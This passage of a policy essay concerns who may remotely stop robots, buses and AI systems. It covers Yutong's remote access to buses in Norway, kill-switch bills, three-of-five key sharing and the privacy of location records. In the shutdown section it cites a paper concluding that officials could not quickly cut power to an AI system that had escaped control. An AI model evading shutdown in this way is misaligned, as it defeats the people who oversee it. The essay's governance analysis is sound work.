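Makers have good reasons to want some control. They know their machines best, they may be the first to spot a dangerous fault, and customers want them to lock stolen robots. A law could allow this but require the maker to list every condition that will stop a machine from running, and to show the owner the reason whenever one does. An undocumented lock would be an offence. Inspectors would have to look for locks in the software itself, since few tests would reproduce a trigger as unusual as a train standing at a rival's workshop for ten days.

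An independent interlock can't make a machine run, so it wouldn't have restarted the Polish trains. But if its log had shown a working tracker and no official order, SPS could have ruled out a regulatory stop on the first day and looked for the cause in Newag's software.

### Chinese buses in Norway

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could update its bus's software remotely, but VDL couldn't. Yutong also had access to the controls for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus or disable it.

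ScandAsia's *Norway reviews cybersecurity after hidden remote-access feature found in Chinese buses* calls the SIM cards hidden, but Ruter's account doesn't use that word. It describes the access as a channel for updates and diagnostics. The bus's cameras weren't connected to the internet, and Ruter had no evidence that anyone had misused the access. Yutong replied that it "strictly complies" with the laws of the countries where its buses run, according to Telegrafi's *'Alarm' in Norway as Chinese-made buses can reportedly be stopped remotely*.

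That reply doesn't address the main worry, which is that Yutong must also obey Chinese law. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If officials in Beijing ordered the company to stop a bus in Oslo, it might have to comply even if it didn't want to. The same worry applies to any government that can give orders to a manufacturer with continuing access to its machines abroad.

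Ruter chose to isolate the buses. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so technicians can block it, or delay updates to inspect them. Ruter is developing firewalls to keep control local and will set stricter security terms when it buys new buses. It warns that later buses, with more driver support and more closely linked systems, will be harder to secure. A driverless bus that needed its maker's servers for maps and remote assistance would be harder still, because it might not work without the connection.

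The American Security Robotics Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, made by companies tied to China or other countries designated as adversaries. This would protect a military base or a federal office more reliably than a firewall, because the agency would no longer have to trust a foreign supplier. But it wouldn't protect a restaurant that buys its own humanoid, or stop a foreign intelligence service from hacking a badly secured American robot.

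A compulsory tracker could help here if each country controlled the keys for machines on its own territory. When a robot arrived, an approved workshop would replace the exporting country's public key with the importing country's, and the tracker would refuse orders from anyone else. The workshop would also have to check who could update the tracker's software, because a maker that could install updates could put its own key back.

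### Who may order a shutdown, and when?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models off worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it.

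The order concerned access to software, and the department relied on export controls rather than a law about shutdown. It still shows how a narrow order can have a much wider effect when nobody can apply it only to its intended targets. If a humanoid in Oslo had depended on one of those models, a decision in Washington could have left it without guidance. An order to stop "all robots owned by foreigners" would cause a similar problem if the register didn't record owners' nationality.

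Frazier and Klaassen (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is "dangerously unclear" who triggers an AI kill switch, what it shuts off, and when that is justified. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts are still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have an answer to each of these concerns. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the bill puts one department, Homeland Security, in charge. Nobody would then have to argue about who has authority in an emergency. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) points to milder options than a full shutdown, and Lieu says the power is needed to prevent catastrophic harm.

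The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) traces the bill to scenarios inspired by science fiction and argues that the switch will cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That is a serious possibility if one order can stop every machine at once, but much less likely if an officer can stop only the car in front of her.

Another objection is that carrying out a shutdown is harder than deciding on one. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. Officials might not be able to find the computers, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting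 how to carry out the decision.

Compulsory interlocks would largely solve this second problem for robots. Who can order a shutdown would then matter more, because a bad order would no longer fail for lack of a working switch.

Mobile machines also need a different standard for shutdown from large AI models. A threshold of "catastrophic harm" would prevent an officer from stopping a single delivery robot rolling towards a railway line, while a looser one, such as "public safety", might let a minister stop every robotaxi heading for a protest. A better rule would permit an immediate stop only if a milder order wouldn't work in time and the machine was either about to injure somebody or blocking an emergency route.

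Industrial plants offer a model for making such rules precise. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have standard systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers choose those conditions in advance, so nobody has to debate them during an emergency. A regulator could do the same for some robot faults, such as speeding or leaving a permitted area, but a police operation or a suspected hijacking needs a person's judgement.

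The authority could then depend on how much an order would disrupt. For example:

| Order | Who could give it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one dangerous machine | One trained officer, or the operator | A supervisor reviews it within an hour |
| Keep machines out of a street | The emergency dispatcher | It expires after two hours unless renewed |
| Park every machine with a faulty program | Three of five key holders | A judge reviews it within a day |
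| Withdraw a company's permit | The regulator, after a hearing | The company can appeal before it takes effect |

### Three keys out of five

Requiring three of five holders to approve an order makes it much harder for one thief or one corrupt official to stop a fleet. Each holder has a share of the signing key, and no computer ever has the whole key. Any three can use their shares to produce a single valid signature, which the tracker checks in the usual way.

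Suppose each holder has a 5% chance a year of falling under somebody else's control, through hacking, bribery or threats. If one holder had the whole key, the risk of misuse would be 5%. With five holders and a requirement for three, an attacker has to control three, four or all five. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

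or about 0.12%. The system also has to work when officials need it. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, the same calculation gives a 99% chance that at least three can respond.

| Approvals needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 90% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99% |
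| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 59% |

Giving five people a complete key each would be far worse than having one holder, because an attacker could target the weakest of the five. Requiring all five to act together would make misuse extremely unlikely, but four times out of ten at least one of them would be asleep or out of contact. Requiring any three of the five is a good compromise.

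These figures assume that an attack on one holder doesn't make an attack on another more likely, and that one holder's absence doesn't affect the others. If all five used the same signing device, and it had a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed every share, the risk of misuse would rise to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the original figure. An earthquake could also cut off all five at once. The holders should therefore use different equipment, work in different cities, and be reachable in more than one way.

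Key sharing protects well against a rogue official but only weakly against a determined government. If all five keyholders work for the same minister, one instruction could be enough to get three signatures. Legislators could instead choose a judge, the transport regulator, the fire service, the police and an independent auditor as keyholders, and make it unlawful for ministers to instruct them. A parliament with a large majority could still change that law.

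Gathering three approvals also takes time. If it takes two minutes, a car at 15 m/s covers 1.8 km before anyone can send the order. An officer acting alone therefore needs to be able to stop a single car, and that power needs its own limits.

One such limit would restrict a city officer's key to machines inside the city. Each tracker would check that it was within the boundary before accepting a command, so a thief who stole the key in Tallinn couldn't use it on machines in Riga. The check depends on satellite positioning, so someone who sent false satellite signals might get round it, but they would have to send them near every target.

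A rate limit restricts how many machines one key can stop in a given time. If an officer may stop ten an hour and the police notice the theft of her key after three hours, the thief can stop at most 30 of the city's 2,000 machines. A tracker can't enforce the limit alone because it has no record of the orders sent to other machines. A second server has to count the orders and add its own signature to those within the limit, and trackers should reject any order without it. If a real emergency requires more than ten stops an hour, the three holders can raise the limit.

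A public log makes secret use difficult. Before a tracker acts on an order, it checks for a signed receipt showing that a log has recorded the order. The public could see when each order was issued, which authority issued it, why, and how many machines it affected. The exact location and any personal details would stay private until it was safe to release them. Several organisations should run copies of the log, and any of them should be able to issue the receipt, so that an attacker can't block every stop order by disabling one server.

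### What a robot's location reveals

Stopping a machine attracts attention, but somebody can read location reports for years unnoticed. A delivery robot's route shows who ordered from a pharmacy at midnight. A robotaxi's record may connect a passenger's home to a cancer clinic or a political meeting. In a street of detached houses, a position accurate to ten metres usually identifies the household. In a block of 60 flats, it doesn't unless other information, such as a regular delivery time, identifies the customer.

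Robots may already be sending data without their owners' knowledge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the Unitree G1 sent sensor readings and information about its own condition to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They considered this a violation of the European Union's data protection law. If tracking were compulsory, everyone would at least know that robots were reporting, but it would also give the government a great deal of information.

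Los Angeles has required similar tracking for rental scooters. From 2018, the city's transport department, LADOT, required rental companies to get a permit, whose conditions included disclosing real-time location data for every scooter (Gonzalez, 2023, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep’t of Transp*). The companies sent the data in a common format called the Mobility Data Specification. The data located scooters to within a few dozen feet and included their routes, but not the riders' names.

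Location data can identify people even when it doesn't include their names. The ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a trip from somebody's home to a therapist's office. Anyone who knows who lives at the first address can guess who went to the second. Seven technologists, planners and researchers argued in a brief that the trial court was wrong to treat the scooter data as anonymous (Albert, 2021, *Clinic Files Technologists’ Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*).

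Justin Sanchez, who rode the scooters, sued the city, arguing that the permit condition violated California law and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. His strongest precedent was *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court case in which investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, about 100 positions a day, without a warrant. The court ruled 5–4 that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records.

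Before *Carpenter*, the government could usually rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else, such as a bank. The Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to the phone location records in *Carpenter* because people carry phones almost everywhere and phones produce these records without their owners doing anything.

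In May 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Sanchez. The Federal Docket's *Sanchez v. LADOT (9th Cir. May 2022)* (2022) reports that the court applied the third-party doctrine to the scooter data. Judge Hurwitz's opinion, *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot*, distinguishes scooters from phones because a rider chooses to share a location with the company for each trip, and the scooter's next renter is usually someone else, so its record doesn't follow one person all day.

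The ruling helps supporters of compulsory tracking, because a robot permit could contain almost the same condition. But ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) points out that the court did not decide whether police need a warrant to demand a particular customer's records. A city could therefore be allowed to collect every robotaxi's location but still need a warrant to look up one passenger.

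A robotaxi resembles the scooter in *Sanchez* because it carries many people, each of whom books a ride. A humanoid robot that accompanies one disabled person to work, to the shops and to the doctor is much more like the phone in *Carpenter*. If its tracker reported every minute, it would send 1,440 positions a day, about 14 times as many as the phone company had recorded. A court might well require a warrant for that data, even though the robot's owner knew about the tracker.

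### Live reports or sealed records?

The tracker could encrypt its position reports so that the regulator's server stores them but can't read them. Reading them would require a warrant and the consent of three of five key holders, as with a fleet order. The warrant would name a machine and a period, and the holders would release a key for that period only.

| | Reports that officials can always read | Sealed records opened by warrant |
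|---|---|---|
| Finding a machine that has just left a crash | Immediate | Too slow without an emergency exception |
| Investigating an accident next day | Easy | Easy once a judge agrees |
| Clearing robotaxis from a street | Officials can see which cars are there | Trackers can check a boundary themselves |
| An employee looking up a neighbour | Possible, and hard to spot | Needs the help of three key holders |
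| A thief copying the database | Reveals everyone's journeys | Reveals very little without the keys |

Sealed records are better for privacy and for most investigations, but they can't replace live reports in an emergency. If a judge takes an hour to approve a request, a stolen car travelling at 30 m/s may be 108 km away by then. If officials can never read the reports in time, the system doesn't provide useful real-time tracking.

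A combination would work for most machines. The tracker would normally send a heartbeat and a sealed position. It would switch to readable positions after a collision, a theft report, a detected hijacking or a signed emergency request, and log the change. A judge would review every emergency request within a day or two. The operator could still follow its own robots, as it must to run a service, so its records would need protection too.

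Even when a tracker's messages are encrypted, the phone company can see which mast it is using, and the timing of the messages may show when a robot is busy. Customers' names are safer in a separate system, because a regulator looking for a stalled robot doesn't need to know who placed the order.

Deleting old records limits the damage from a breach or a change of government. If the regulator keeps a fleet's 144 million daily reports for 30 days, a thief who also has the keys can read 4.3 billion positions. Keeping them for only a day reduces that to 144 million. A sensible compromise is to delete routine records after a few days and keep only those connected to a reported incident, because some victims need time to come forward. The Federal Docket reports that LADOT could store its scooter data under the city's existing retention rules, but an ordinary records schedule may keep such sensitive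 data too long.

### Notice, appeal and compensation

An owner whose robot stops should be able to find out immediately whether it has broken down or somebody has stopped it. SPS spent months without that information. Every order should come with a notice stating who gave it, why, what the machine may still do and when the order ends. A robotaxi should show its passenger a simpler message and a phone number that somebody answers. Police chasing a suspect may need to withhold the reason at first, but a judge should decide how long they can keep it secret.

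An appeal before the stop makes sense in a permit dispute, because a company that files its paperwork late can safely keep operating for another week. An emergency, such as a car on a railway crossing, leaves no time for an appeal, so the machine should stop first and the order should lapse after perhaps 24 hours unless a judge confirms it. The authority then has to justify keeping the machine locked, and a small owner doesn't have to hire a lawyer to get it released.

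If a shutdown order lapses automatically, a dangerous robot could start again because a clerk missed a deadline. The lock could instead change to a low speed limit, or the operator could be required to confirm that it has repaired the fault before the robot restarts. If the fault is in shared software, the judge might reasonably extend the order until engineers have tested a fix.

Making regulators compensate companies for needlessly broad shutdowns would give officials a reason to keep orders narrow. Suppose a delivery robot earns €80 a day and a regulator stops all 500 of a company's robots for three days because 40 have faulty software. The company loses €120,000 in income, whereas stopping only the 40 would have cost it €9,600. If the regulator could have identified those 40 from the register, it should pay the €110,400 difference.

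An authority that orders a shutdown shouldn't compensate a company for stopping dangerous machines, because the company had no right to run them. The authority also shouldn't have to pay whenever a reasonable suspicion turns out to be wrong, since an officer who feared a large bill might hesitate to stop a robot heading for a playground. A fund financed by permit fees could pay the company instead. But if the order was malicious, or so broad that no reasonable official would have given it, the fund should be able to recover the money from the authority responsible.

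Restaurants, shops and passengers would also lose money or time, and administering payments to all of them would be expensive. The law could reserve automatic payments for operators and for people who were injured or suffered a substantial loss, and leave smaller claims to the company's customer service.

### Machines that people depend on for care

Compensation does little to help someone who can't get out of bed without a robot. If a humanoid is lifting a patient when a stop order arrives, it has to lower the patient before it kneels. If it stops between visits, the patient may be unharmed at first, but by evening may have missed a meal and several doses of medicine.

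Exempting care robots from remote shutdown would leave patients with the least protection, even though a hijacked robot holding a patient is more dangerous than one carrying parcels. It would be better to give care robots a special safe stop. The robot would finish or reverse any lift in progress, move away from the patient and lock its arms, while its alarm button and voice link to a human carer kept working. If the shutdown order did not involve immediate danger, as in a permit dispute, the robot could keep running until a replacement arrived.

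The operator's permit should require it to arrange replacement care in advance. A company with 200 patients and ten reserve carers could handle the loss of a few robots, but not a software fault that stopped all of them. If each carer could make eight visits a day, only 80 patients would get a visit, leaving 120 without one. The regulator would need to arrange help from other providers before it stopped the fleet, unless the fault made it too dangerous to keep the robots running in the meantime.

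Officials could mark care robots in the register so that they get extra time before shutdown, but the mark would reveal that somebody at the address was ill or disabled. The tracker could store the mark instead and send it only in reply to a signed stop order, and the sender would then know to alert a carer. An owner might mark an ordinary robot to gain the extra time, so only approved workshops should set the mark, and only on models certified for care. The extra time should also be limited, perhaps to two minutes for putting a patient down. The interlock would then cut the power while brakes held the robot's arms in place.
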